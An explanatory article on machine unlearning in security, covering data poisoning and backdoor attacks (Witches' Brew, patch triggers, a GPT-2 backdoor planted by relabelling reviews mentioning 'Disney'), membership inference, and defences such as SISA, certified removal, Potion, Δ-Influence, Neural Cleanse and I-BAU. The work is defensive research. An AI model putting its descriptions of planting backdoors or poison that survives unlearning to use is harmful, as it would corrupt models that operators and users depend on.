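# Machine unlearning in security: a defence, a weakness and a tool of attack

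## What machine unlearning is and why it matters for security

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that chosen training data no longer influence it. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, until the model does well on a collection of examples. If a company later deletes one of those examples from its database, the weights don't change, so they still contain whatever the example contributed. Unlearning aims to remove that contribution, preferably without retraining the model from scratch.

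*Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) introduced the term "machine unlearning" and gave three reasons why a system might have to forget data. The first was privacy, since people withdraw their data and some laws give them a right to do so. The second was usefulness. A member of their laboratory at Columbia University lent his laptop to a friend who searched for a television show, and he kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he deleted the search. The third was security. An attacker who pollutes a malware detector's training data with crafted records corrupts the detector, and the operator must remove the records' effect before anyone can rely on it again. Three of the four systems tested in the paper had to recover from pollution attacks that Cao and Yang had designed.

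Speed matters to a defender because a polluted detector stays weak until the repair is complete. On a collection of JavaScript malware from Huawei, retraining a detector called Zozzle without the polluted data took a day and two hours, while Cao and Yang's method took less than a second. The method works because Zozzle's classifier uses counts, such as the number of malicious programs that contain a certain piece of code. To forget a program, the system subtracts it from the stored counts and recomputes the probabilities, which gives the same result as retraining.

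A neural network has no such stored totals. It trains on the data many times in small random batches, and each adjustment to its weights depends on all the earlier ones. For this iterative training, Cao and Yang proposed removing the record and resuming from the finished weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, objected that for deep networks the result can diverge without bound. Most later research concerns ways around this difficulty.

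### The retrained model as the standard

The full training set $D$ consists of the forget set $D_f$, which holds the records to remove, and the retain set $D_r = D \setminus D_f$, which holds the rest. Running a training algorithm $A$ on $D$ produced the current model, $A(D)$. Running the same algorithm from scratch on the retain set alone produces the retrained model, $A(D_r)$. This is the usual standard of comparison, and after good unlearning nobody should be able to tell the unlearned model from a retrained one. Cao and Yang measured this as the share of test inputs on which the unlearned and retrained systems gave the same prediction, right or wrong. Three of their systems reached 100%, and a spam filter for social networks reached 99.4%.

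Training involves randomness, so training the same network twice on the same data produces two different sets of weights, and there is no single retrained model to compare against. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore compare distributions of models. Unlearning is exact if training on $D$ and then removing $D_f$ yields models with the same distribution as training on $D_r$ from the start. Nobody can verify this by inspecting a single finished model, since the same weights could arise with or without the record, so the evidence has to come from the procedure.

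Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to come close to the retrained model, rather than match it exactly, with less computation than retraining. Researchers then measure how close it comes by experiment or, in favourable cases, prove it.

Some defenders do not need exact unlearning. Bourtoule and colleagues left poisoning out of their scope because an operator cleaning up after an attack wants to undo the damage to accuracy. That is a much weaker requirement than producing a model from the same distribution as models trained without the data. Someone who withdraws a medical record needs the stronger guarantee, because a model can be accurate and still carry traces of the record.

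### Retraining, whole or in parts

Full retraining is exact because the operator deletes the forget set and repeats the whole training run without it. For a large model with frequent deletion requests, this soon becomes too expensive.

Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the retraining needed for exact unlearning by limiting in advance how far any record's influence can spread. Their scheme is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. Suppose an operator divides a data set of 100,000 records into ten shards of 10,000 and trains a model independently on each. The ten models classify new inputs by vote. When a deletion request arrives, the operator removes the record from its shard and retrains that shard's model on the remaining 9,999. The other nine models were not trained on the record, so they need no change. Each deletion therefore requires retraining on about a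 tenth of the data, and the unlearning is still exact.

Slicing reduces the retraining work further. Within each shard, the operator adds the data in steps, say ten slices, and stores the weights before adding each new slice. Retraining can then restart from the last state stored before the deleted record was added. This saves nothing if the record is in the first slice, but cuts the work for that shard by a factor of 5.5 if it is in the last. With $S$ shards and $R$ slices, the best-case speed-up for a single request is $(R+1)S/2$, which is 55 here.

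The speed-up shrinks when deletion requests arrive in batches. Ten random deletions affect six or seven of the ten shards on average, and thirty affect nearly all of them. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding helps only when there are fewer than three times as many requests as shards. In their experiments, with 20 shards and 50 slices, retraining was 4.63 times faster for 8 requests on a data set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the speed-up for 39 requests was only 1.36 times. Accuracy (counting an answer as right if the correct class was among the top five guesses) fell by 19.45 points, because each small model saw too few examples of each class. Starting from an already trained network reduced that loss to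 about 2 points. SISA also has to be in place before training begins, so it can't help an operator who discovers a problem in an ordinary model.

### Gradient ascent

For an ordinary model, the simplest approximate method is to run training backwards. Training computes the gradient, the direction in which a change of the weights $\theta$ raises the loss (the numerical measure of error) fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way. Gradient ascent unlearning takes the step uphill instead, using the forget set:

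$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta; D_f)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The method needs only the forget set and a few updates, which explains its popularity for language models.

Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. It is about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9 and about 6.9 at one in a thousand, and it has no upper limit. A model retrained without the deleted records would have a moderate loss on them, but gradient ascent keeps raising the loss beyond that level. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that this can make weights and gradients grow without bound, since the gradient does not shrink as the loss rises. In practice, according to *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025), the technique often works for small forget sets and a few passes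 over them, but a long run can leave the whole model practically unusable, which researchers call catastrophic collapse.

The standard remedy adds a term for the retain set. In the version that *SIMU* (2025) sets out under the name gradient difference, the operator minimises

$$-L(\theta; D_f) + L(\theta; D_r)$$

so that each update pushes the loss up on the forget set and down on the data that stay. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) adds a further restraint, a smaller step for the ascent than for the descent. The retain term helps with side effects, which have a simple source. To a first approximation, one ascent step on $D_f$ changes the loss on any other set of data by $\eta$ times the inner product of the two gradients, so records that resemble the forget set suffer along with it. *Confess What You Know* (2026) uses a first-order estimate of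 this kind to study deletion requests that do not match what a model memorised, for instance requests that name data it never saw. The retain term does not remove the underlying instability, though: *Stable Forgetting* shows weights growing excessively under gradient difference too, with the ascent as the main cause.

A more serious doubt is whether gradient ascent removes the knowledge from the model. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites a proof that, in networks with very many weights, ascent raises the loss on the forget set but leaves the internal representations largely intact. The model then stops giving the answer but keeps the information it used to produce it. Newer methods mostly address collapse. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) traces the development from plain ascent to negative preference optimization, a training objective that Zhang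 and co-workers introduced in 2024 to address collapse. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) describes a method that uses only gradient descent. It first trains the model to memorise the forget set even more strongly, then extrapolates from the result to a model that has forgotten it.

### Influence functions and certified removal

Plain ascent knows the direction of a record's pull on the weights but not how far the pull moved them. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, supply an estimate of the distance. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them to modern machine learning in order to trace a prediction back to the training examples responsible for it, and researchers on unlearning later took over the formula. For a model fitted to $n$ records, the estimated weights without record $z$ are

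$$\theta_{-z} \approx \theta + \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

This step changes the weights to increase the loss on $z$, with a correction by $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. $H$ measures how sharply the average loss curves as the weights move in each direction.

For example, suppose a model is a single number fitted by least squares to the readings 1, 2, 3, 4 and a planted 10. The fitted value is their mean, 4. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for the planted reading is $4 - 10 = -6$ and $H$ is 1, so the estimate after removal is $4 - 6/5 = 2.8$. The mean of the other four readings is 2.5. The estimate is slightly off because $H$ and $n$ still include the planted reading. Using the curvature of the remaining four readings instead changes the step to $-6/4$ and gives exactly 2.5.

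The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Neural networks break both assumptions. For a model with $p$ weights, forming and inverting $H$ also takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations, so Koh and Liang used approximations that avoid writing the matrix out. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, their predicted changes in loss closely matched those from retraining.

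Even a close approximation can give a deleted record away. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, offer a neat illustration: a linear model in which each record alone determines one weight. If a record was never there, its weight is exactly zero. An approximate method that leaves the weight at 0.001 has come very near the retrained model, and anyone who looks at the weights can still see that the record was in the training set. Guo and colleagues therefore defined certified removal, which is approximate unlearning with a proved bound on how far anyone can tell the result from retraining. For every set of models $T$, the bound reads

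$$e^{-\epsilon} \le \frac{P(\text{unlearned model} \in T)}{P(\text{retrained model} \in T)} \le e^{\epsilon}$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the probabilities differ by at most about a tenth. At $\epsilon = 1$, the value used in several of their experiments, they can differ by a factor of up to 2.7. A looser form of the definition also allows a small probability $\delta$ that the bound fails.

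To achieve this, the operator adds a random term to the loss during training, which shifts the weights slightly and unpredictably. When a deletion request comes, the operator applies the influence update, using the curvature of the loss on the remaining data, and computes an upper limit on the error it leaves. The random shift can hide only a limited amount of error, called the budget. The operator adds up the error limits from successive deletions and, when the total exceeds the budget, retrains from scratch and resets the total. An attacker can exploit this rule with records chosen to use up the budget quickly.

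In a test on photographs of scenes, Guo and colleagues accepted a drop in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3% so that the model could support more than 10,000 removals before retraining. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training. They gave poisoning as one motive for the work, but their proof covers only models with a convex loss, such as linear classifiers. It can cover the last layer of a deep network if the layers below were trained on public data that nobody will ask to withdraw, or with their own privacy guarantee. Guo and colleagues give no comparable guarantee for an ordinary deep network as a whole.

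### Poisoning, backdoors and membership inference

Data poisoning means inserting or altering training data to make the trained model misbehave. Cao and Yang describe an attack by Nelson and colleagues on a spam filter. Filter operators set up bait addresses and treat everything that arrives there as spam, so the attackers could poison the training data without breaking into the filter or changing any labels. They sent the bait addresses messages full of words that also occur in legitimate mail, and the filter trained on these messages classified 60% of legitimate mail as spam.

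Poisoning can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues (2025), in *How Secure Is Forgetting?*, write this as $F(x) = y$ for a clean input and $F(x + \Delta) = y_t$ for the same input with trigger $\Delta$, where $y$ is the true label and $y_t$ is the label the attacker chose. For example, a face-recognition lock's training set might include photographs of various people wearing a small yellow sticker, all labelled with one employee's name. The lock then recognises people correctly when they aren't wearing the sticker, but opens for any stranger who is. Ordinary accuracy tests miss this because none of the test photographs contain the sticker. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen label.

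In membership inference, an attacker uses a model's outputs, without altering the model, to work out whether a given record was in the training data. For example, if a model was trained on the patients of a clinic for one disease, an attacker who has a neighbour's medical details can submit them to the model. If the model is markedly more confident than it is about comparable strangers, the attacker concludes that the neighbour was a patient. To judge how large a difference in confidence indicates membership, the attacker can train imitation models on data of known membership and compare their outputs for records inside and outside the training set. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, point out that such an attack can also test unlearning, because if it still identifies a record after deletion, the model has kept some trace of that record.

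### Who can act, and at which stage

A service that accepts deletion requests gives outsiders more ways to affect a model than one that only answers questions. Liu and colleagues divide its operation into training, unlearning and the period afterwards. They distinguish between those who contribute data, those who request deletions and those who use the model. This list should also include anyone who has the model's weights, whether they operate the service or downloaded the weights from a public source.

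| Actor | Stage | What the actor controls | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data contributor | Training | Some of the records in $D$ | Plants poison, or records whose later deletion will do harm |
| Requester | Unlearning | Which records go, and when | Asks for deletions that damage the model or burden the operator |
| User of the model | Afterwards, often before as well | The inputs, with a view of answers or scores (black-box access) | Compares answers from before and after a deletion |
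| Holder of the weights | Any time after training | The weights themselves (white-box access) | Searches them for traces of deleted data, or runs unlearning for an end of their own |

One person can fill several of these roles, and the combinations are more dangerous than any role alone. The contributor and the requester are naturally the same person, since whoever supplied a record is the one entitled to withdraw it. That person decides both what enters the training set and what later leaves it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) warn in *Machine Unlearning* that the operator may also be dishonest and, to save resources or preserve the model's performance, claim to have removed data when it has not.

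Unlearning has three roles in security. As a defence, it lets an operator remove the effects of poisoned data, a backdoor or the traces of a private record from a model already in service. It is also a weakness, and *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives two causes. Comparing the model before and after a deletion can reveal the deleted data, and anyone with the power to delete data can use it to change how the model behaves. Finally, unlearning is a tool of attack, because someone who holds the weights can use the same algorithms to remove something the developer put there on purpose. The defensive role is the oldest, and in its simplest form the operator already knows which records are bad.

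## Removing poisoned training data after it has been found

Cao and Yang were the first to repair polluted systems, and their results matched retraining almost perfectly. The systems worked from stored totals, and Cao and Yang knew exactly what to subtract because they had added the polluted data themselves.

An operator under attack has no list of the poisoned records, and nobody can check millions of training records by hand. In 2018, *Efficient Repair of Polluted Machine Learning Systems via Causal Unlearning* introduced KARMA, which starts from inputs that the polluted system got wrong and searches for the training records that caused the errors, so that the operator can remove them.

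Deep networks make poisoned data harder to find and its effects harder to remove. Even with a complete list of the poisoned examples, the operator has no totals from which to subtract their contributions, and must either retrain the network or use an approximate method. If the list is incomplete, even retraining can fail.

### When the operator has the complete list

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested eight approximate unlearning methods in the best case for a defender, where the forget set contained every poisoned record and nothing else. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, for 100 passes over CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They also took GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights, and trained it further on 25,000 film reviews to classify each as positive or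 negative. Each unlearning method could use up to 10% of the computation used for the original training, which they consider generous for a large model. In most experiments, 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data was poisoned.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tried several kinds of poison, because attackers may want different things. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's accuracy on everything. In their version, the attacker picks a set of weights that performs badly, then alters the poison images until their gradient cancels the gradient of the clean data at those weights. Training stops where the gradient is zero, so it can settle on the bad model. They put no limit on how much the attacker could alter the images, and they concede that this attack may not be realistic.

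Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one particular input without affecting the others. In an attack called Witches' Brew, an attacker who wants a certain photograph of a dog classified as a truck takes ordinary photographs of trucks and adds a faint pattern to each. The attacker computes the patterns so that training on these trucks pushes the weights in the same direction as training on the dog photograph labelled as a truck. The attack is hard to spot because every label is correct. For GPT-2, Pawelczyk and colleagues instead planted a backdoor by changing the labels of all 355 training reviews that contained the word "Disney".

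Their last poison does no harm at all. It exists to measure unlearning.

### How the Gaussian test measures what remains

The tester picks some training images, adds random Gaussian noise to each, and keeps a copy of the noise. The noise follows no pattern, so it barely affects the model's accuracy, but it enters the gradients during training and leaves a slight imprint on the weights. After unlearning, the tester goes back to each clean original and computes $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This is the change to the image that would raise the loss fastest. The tester then compares $g$ with the stored noise $\xi$:

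$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi \rangle}{\varepsilon \, \lVert g \rVert}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model never met this noise, then $\xi$ is unrelated to $g$ and the values of $I$ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the model still carries an imprint of the noise, the mean moves away from 0.

In one example, with 750 noisy images, the mean was 0.346 away from zero before unlearning and 0.234 away afterwards. For noise that the model had never seen, it was 0.013. A shift of 0.234 is too small to reveal much about any single image, since the values have a spread of 1. But averaging over 750 images reduces the standard error to about 0.04, which puts the remaining shift about six standard errors from zero. The test therefore needs only one trained model, whereas the more sensitive forms of membership inference need hundreds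 of imitation models.

Pawelczyk and colleagues mostly report the result as a detection rate. They set the threshold on $I$ so that it wrongly flags 1% of cases with fresh noise, then count how many of the poisoned images it flags. After perfect unlearning this should also be 1%. For ResNet-18 with 750 poisoned images, it was 2.8% before unlearning. The following figures are for the same setting after unlearning:

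| Method | What it does | Test accuracy | Poisoned images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Trains from scratch without the poison | 89.9% | 1% in theory |
| Gradient descent | Continues training on the retain set | 90.2% | 2.8% |
| Noisy gradient descent | The same, with random noise added to each step | 87.3% | 1.5% |
| CFk | Continues training only the last layers on the retain set | 90.2% | 2.7% |
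| EUk | Resets the last layers and retrains them on the retain set | 88.8% | 2.6% |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the forget set | 62.1% | 1.8% |
| NegGrad+ | Combines ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set | 85% | 2.4% |

Noisy gradient descent came closest here, and it lowered accuracy by less than 3 points. This result did not carry over to the language model, GPT-2. With 2.5% of the reviews poisoned and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the method lowered the detection rate from 14.3% to 11%, but accuracy fell to 81.4%, compared with 88.5% for retraining.

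An ordinary membership inference test would have missed most of this. The test classes a record as training data if the model's loss on that record is below a threshold, and nearly all the unlearning methods passed it. They passed because the test is weak. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it could hardly recognise training records even before unlearning.

### Damage that unlearning repaired and damage it left

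A trace of harmless noise matters little to an operator who only wants to undo an attack. The results for harmful poisons are more relevant, and they are more mixed than the paper's title suggests.

Indiscriminate poisoning with 1,250 images lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 69.62%. Retraining raised it to 89.24%. Continuing to train on the clean data, for a tenth of the original number of passes, raised it to 86.69%, about 87% of the gain from retraining. SCRUB, a method that trains a copy of the model to agree with the original on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set, reached 84.15%. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB completely fails against this kind of poison, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures. Other methods lowered accuracy further, CFk to 63.80% and EUk to 43.26%, while gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced the model to guessing among the ten classes.

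The failure against targeted attacks is more serious because the attacker's goal survived. Continued training kept ResNet-18 accurate but left most of the poison's effect in place. Gradient ascent weakened the attack but lowered accuracy by well over 10 points. Resetting the last layers of GPT-2 left the model unable to produce an answer, and its accuracy dropped to zero. None of the eight methods matched retraining on both accuracy and removal of the poison.

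Witches' Brew fooled the classifier on only about 30% of the 100 test images that Pawelczyk and colleagues chose as targets. Their findings on targeted image poisoning therefore come from the minority of attacks that worked.

### Why the poison stays in the weights

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. The simpler is that poison moves the weights further than the same number of ordinary records would, so undoing it takes more steps than the budget allows. They tested this with logistic regression, a linear classifier, on features from a ResNet-18. Its loss has a single lowest point, so there is only one possible "model without these records". Removing 384 poisoned records shifted the weights much more than removing 384 random clean ones.

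Their other explanation is that continued training can only move the weights in directions where the clean data produce a gradient. Suppose a classifier has a weight for a pixel that is black in every clean photograph. The clean data give no gradient for that weight, whatever its value. If that pixel is bright in the poison photographs, training on them can give the weight a large value, and further training on clean photographs will not undo this (unless the training procedure also shrinks all weights slightly at each step, as many do). The operator has to use the poison itself to correct the weight.

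The test used artificial data with 1,000 features, of which only the first 50 carried useful information. The shift in the weights needed to undo the poison was nearly at a right angle to the steps that the clean data produced. It also took 3,200 random clean records to move the weights as far as 1,000 poisoned ones did.

The direction argument would explain why a targeted attack still works after unlearning with methods that train only on the retain set. It fits the other results less well, because the artificial experiment used indiscriminate poison, and continued training largely repaired the damage from that kind of poison in the real network. Both checks also used linear models, whose weights respond to data much more simply than a deep network's do. Distance and direction are plausible reasons, but the experiments don't show how much each contributes in a deep network.

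### When part of the poison is missing from the list

All of this assumed that the operator had found every poisoned record. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) study what a developer can do after detecting that some of the training data was manipulated or wrong. They call this task corrective unlearning, and it includes the common case where the developer has identified only some of the bad data.

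Retraining from scratch is not a safe fallback when the operator has found only some of the poisoned data. For example, an attacker might put a small white patch on 1,000 of the 50,000 photographs in a training set and label them all "aeroplane". If the operator finds 300 of them, deletes them and retrains, the other 700 remain. The share of poison falls only from 2% to 1.4%, and the new model still learns to associate the patch with "aeroplane". In the standard test of this problem, 100 poisoned photographs out of 50,000 are enough to plant a backdoor.

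This is still exact unlearning, since the 300 deleted records have no influence on the retrained model. But the attack does not depend on those particular records.

Many approximate methods fail for the same reason. They protect accuracy by continuing to train on the retain set, which contains the 700 poisoned examples that were missed. SCRUB, for example, alternates between passes over the forget set, which remove the trigger, and passes over the retain set, which teach it again. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) reports that in experiments by Goel and colleagues, SCRUB had limited success, and only once the operator had found at least 80% of the poison.

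One method did better, because it involves no training. Selective synaptic dampening, or SSD, edits the weights directly. It estimates how important each weight is to the forget set and how important it is to the training data as a whole, then shrinks the weights that matter disproportionately to the forget set. If $F_i$ is the importance of weight $\theta_i$ to the forget set and $D_i$ its importance to all the data, the rule is

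$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\!\left(\lambda \frac{D_i}{F_i},\, 1\right)\theta_i \quad \text{if } F_i > \alpha D_i$$

and all other weights stay as they are. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, a weight that is 50 times as important to the poison as to the data in general shrinks to a fiftieth of its size, and one that is 3 times as important does not change. The undiscovered 700 are part of $D$, but as 1.4% of the average they do little to protect the weights that the trigger uses. And because the 300 known photographs have the same patch as the unknown ones, the weights that respond to the patch in the former are the ones that respond to it in the latter.

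However, SSD also makes the model less accurate. Schoepf and colleagues report that in tests by Goel and colleagues, accuracy fell by 5.68 points on average and by up to 20 in the worst cases.

### Making the edit more precise

Schoepf and colleagues trace this damage to two causes, and Potion corrects both. One is the setting of $\alpha$, which determines how aggressively the method edits. Trying many values and keeping the one that removes the most poison with the least loss of accuracy on the retain set is unreliable here, because that set still contains 700 poisoned photographs labelled "aeroplane". When the edit succeeds, the model stops calling them "aeroplane", and each correct answer counts as an error. The measured accuracy therefore falls, and the search stops too early.

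Reducing the model's agreement with the forget set's labels as far as possible is also a mistake. If the attacker chose the poisoned photographs at random from ten equal classes, about a tenth of them actually show aeroplanes. Their labels are correct, so a repaired model should still agree with them. Bringing agreement down to zero would require damaging the model until it misclassifies real aeroplanes.

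Potion's search therefore does not use the retain set to choose its stopping point. It starts with a weak edit and strengthens it in steps of 10%. After each step it measures how often the model still gives the attacker's label to the known poisoned examples, and it stops when that rate has fallen to 20% of its original value. Schoepf and colleagues chose 20% to leave a margin above the expected 10%. The approach assumes that the edit disables the trigger before it damages the rest of the model, as they observed in their experiments.

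The other cause is noise in the importance estimates. The method divides one estimate by another, so when the estimate for the general data happens to be near zero, the ratio becomes very large and the method shrinks a weight that the model needs. An earlier variant of SSD estimated importance from the gradient of the squared length of the model's output. Squaring multiplies each example's contribution by the length of the output, which spreads out the estimates and puts more of them near zero. Potion uses the length without squaring it.

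The standard test covers two image collections, three amounts of poison and discovery rates from 10% to 100%. Schoepf and colleagues measure how much of the poison a method heals, meaning how often the model gives the true class for test images with the trigger, compared with a model that never saw any poison. Averages over all the settings show what each change contributed:

| Repair | Poison healed | Accuracy lost |
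|---|---|---|
| None | 18.24% | – |
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.68% | none |
| SSD | 83.41% | 5.68 points |
| SSD with Potion's search | 87.52% | 3.76 points |
| The same, with importance from the squared output | 92.49% | 2.62 points |
| The same, without the squaring (Potion) | 93.72% | 1.41 points |

The 40.68% average for retraining includes the settings in which the operator had found all the poison, where retraining is perfect by definition, so retraining does worse than that when the list is incomplete. Potion was also faster, taking 11 seconds for the smaller network compared with 141 seconds for retraining. When the operator had found just one poisoned photograph, Potion still healed 68% on average, although the results varied considerably.

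Potion works less well when the trigger is harder to separate from the picture. On Imagenette, a ten-class collection of larger photographs, it healed 97.28% when the trigger was a patch and 80.78% when it was a faint wave pattern over the whole image. With only one known example of the wave pattern, the figure fell to 23.61%, compared with 14.25% for the untreated model. Potion also did worse on the full ImageNet collection, which has a thousand classes, healing 70.83% when the trigger was a patch.

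Some poison has no common trigger. In another test, Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the images in two classes, and no method could repair the model without a full list of the mislabelled images. These images share nothing except that their labels are wrong, so the known ones cannot be used to find the weights that hold the others. Potion does not address this case.

### Working back from a wrong answer

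The alternative is to find more of the poisoned records. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts, like KARMA, from a wrong answer that somebody has noticed, and uses influence functions to find the training records behind it. It needs one misclassified test image and no knowledge of how the attack works.

The direct approach is to estimate how much each training record contributes to the wrong answer and remove the records that contribute most. This has been unreliable in deep networks. Against the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, a leading version of influence functions, which make this kind of estimate, found 17.4% of the poisoned images, and fewer than 1 in 100 of the images it flagged were poisoned.

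Li and colleagues look at how the support changes instead. If a model classifies a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign, the poisoned training images, which are mislabelled stop signs with stickers, strongly support "speed limit" for this picture. The method then pairs the picture with a different, random label and blurs it, rotates it or shifts its colours. The support from the poisoned images collapses, because the model learned from them to link that sticker with that label, and the altered picture breaks the link. The support from most clean images changes only slightly, or in no consistent direction. A clean image's support may still drop sharply under one alteration by chance, so the method repeats the comparison with many alterations and flags only the images whose support drops sharply in nearly all of them.

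Changing the labels alone finds most of the poison, and changing the images as well reduces false alarms. For a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, changing only the labels found 97.5% of the poisoned images, but only 4% of the flagged images were poisoned. Changing both found 99.1% of the poisoned images, and 17.6% of the flagged images were poisoned.

That hit rate is still low. To catch nearly all of 500 poisoned images, the operator throws out about 2,800 images, including some 2,300 clean ones. This is a small loss from a training set of 50,000, and the retrained models kept almost all of their accuracy. It would matter more to an operator with little data. Starting from several misclassified images helps. On Imagenette, where Li and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the training images, using five examples instead of one raised the hit rate for a patch trigger from 49% to 66.7%.

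Li and colleagues count a repair as successful if the attack then works less than 5% of the time. After retraining without the flagged images, their method met this standard in all six combinations of three attacks and two image collections, while the best competing detectors met it in three. The share of poisoned images that had to be removed depended heavily on the attack. A trigger that covers the whole image as a faint frequency pattern kept working unless they removed nearly all of its poisoned images, but a patch trigger stopped working even when some remained.

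The strangest result was for Witches' Brew. On CIFAR-10 the method found only 97 of the 500 poisoned images, but removing those 97 stopped the attack completely. When Li and colleagues instead removed the other 403 and left the 97 in, the attack succeeded every time. An operator facing this attack may therefore not need to find every poisoned image, as long as they find the ones the attack depends on.

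The method depends on someone noticing a wrong answer. Starting the search from a poisoned training image instead works poorly. When Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, the search found 8.4% of the Witches' Brew poison, and the attack still succeeded every time. A Witches' Brew attacker needs the model to fail on just one picture, so the defender has to notice that one failure.

### Whether unlearning is ready for this use

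Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that current unlearning methods are "not yet 'ready for prime time'" and offer little advantage over retraining. This seems right for an operator who has the complete list of poisoned data and can afford to retrain, because retraining on the remaining data removes every attack in their study and no approximate method does so reliably.

Potion's results don't contradict them, because Potion was tested in a case where retraining is the weaker option. The disagreement is about SSD, the method Potion builds on. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Pawelczyk and colleagues report that SSD failed on their poisons at every setting they tried, even with the complete list, and they attribute the difference to their attacks being more adversarial. This is plausible, because a white patch gives SSD a compact set of weights to shrink, while independent random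 noise on each image gives it no common feature. But they tested the original SSD, without Potion's improvements, and Schoepf and colleagues tested neither Witches' Brew nor Gaussian noise. It is therefore not known how Potion would do against a carefully designed targeted attack.

Li and colleagues' results conflict more directly with those of Pawelczyk and colleagues. After their method flagged suspect images, Li and colleagues also tried approximate unlearning in place of retraining, and found that continuing to train on the remaining data removed the poison about as well as retraining did. Pawelczyk and colleagues tried much the same thing on the same kind of network, but their targeted attacks still worked. The two groups used different training protocols, which could explain the conflict because continued training is sensitive to the size and number of steps. In Li and colleagues' tests,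 SSD and SCRUB also removed the poison, but they greatly reduced accuracy because they aggressively forgot the thousands of clean images that had been flagged by mistake.

When an operator deletes a clean image by mistake, continued training only loses the benefit of that image, but methods that actively remove the forget set's influence damage the model with each such mistake. An operator with a short, reliable list of images that share a patch therefore has good reason to try Potion. If the list is long and doubtful, it is safer to retrain, or to continue training and then check that the attack no longer works. All these repairs require the original training data, which someone who has downloaded a finished model usually doesn't have.

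## Removing a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

If an attacker planted a backdoor in a downloaded model, the new owner has no poisoned records to delete and doesn't know what the trigger looks like, or whether there is one. But the owner usually has a small set of clean examples, and several defences need only those and the model's weights.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender can search for a backdoor because it lets a small change to the input produce one particular label. A small yellow patch makes the backdoored face-recognition lock identify any face as the employee the attacker chose. Making the lock identify the same face as any other employee would require altering much of the photograph.

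Neural Cleanse, which Wang and co-workers introduced in 2019, looks for this difference. For each label, it uses the model's gradients to find the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to all the clean photographs. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the rest, it is probably the attacker's target, and the patch is an estimate of the trigger. The defender then pastes the patch onto clean photographs, keeps their correct labels and briefly trains the model on them, so that it learns to ignore the patch. BAERASER, which Yang Liu and co-workers introduced in 2022, also estimates the trigger before removing its effect. It trains a generator to produce a range of possible triggers, then uses gradient ascent to weaken their link to the attacker's label.

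I-BAU, or implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning, merges the two steps into one problem. Zeng and co-workers proposed it in 2021:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le C} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a clean example with correct label $y_i$, $f_\theta$ is the model, $\delta$ is a single pattern added to every example, and $C$ limits its size. The inner maximisation finds the pattern that causes the most error in the current model. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the model gives the correct labels despite the pattern. The two steps alternate. In a backdoored model, the most damaging pattern is likely to work much as the trigger does, so this training removes the shortcut even if the defender never learns the target label. The word "implicit" refers to how the method computes its updates, which account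 for the worst pattern changing whenever the weights do.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested these defences with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, giving the defender 5% of the clean training data. The attack success rates below include results for their own method, BI-BAU.

| Attack and trigger | No defence | Neural Cleanse | I-BAU | BI-BAU |
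|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets: a small patch | 99.7% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Blended: a second image mixed into the picture | 100% | 0% | 46.4% | 0.2% |
| WaNet: a slight warping of the picture | 99.9% | 11.4% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Refool: a reflection, as if seen through glass | 99.3% | 18.3% | 12.3% | 4.1% |
| SIG: faint stripes on correctly labelled images | 99.4% | 99.6% | 93.6% | 0.5% |
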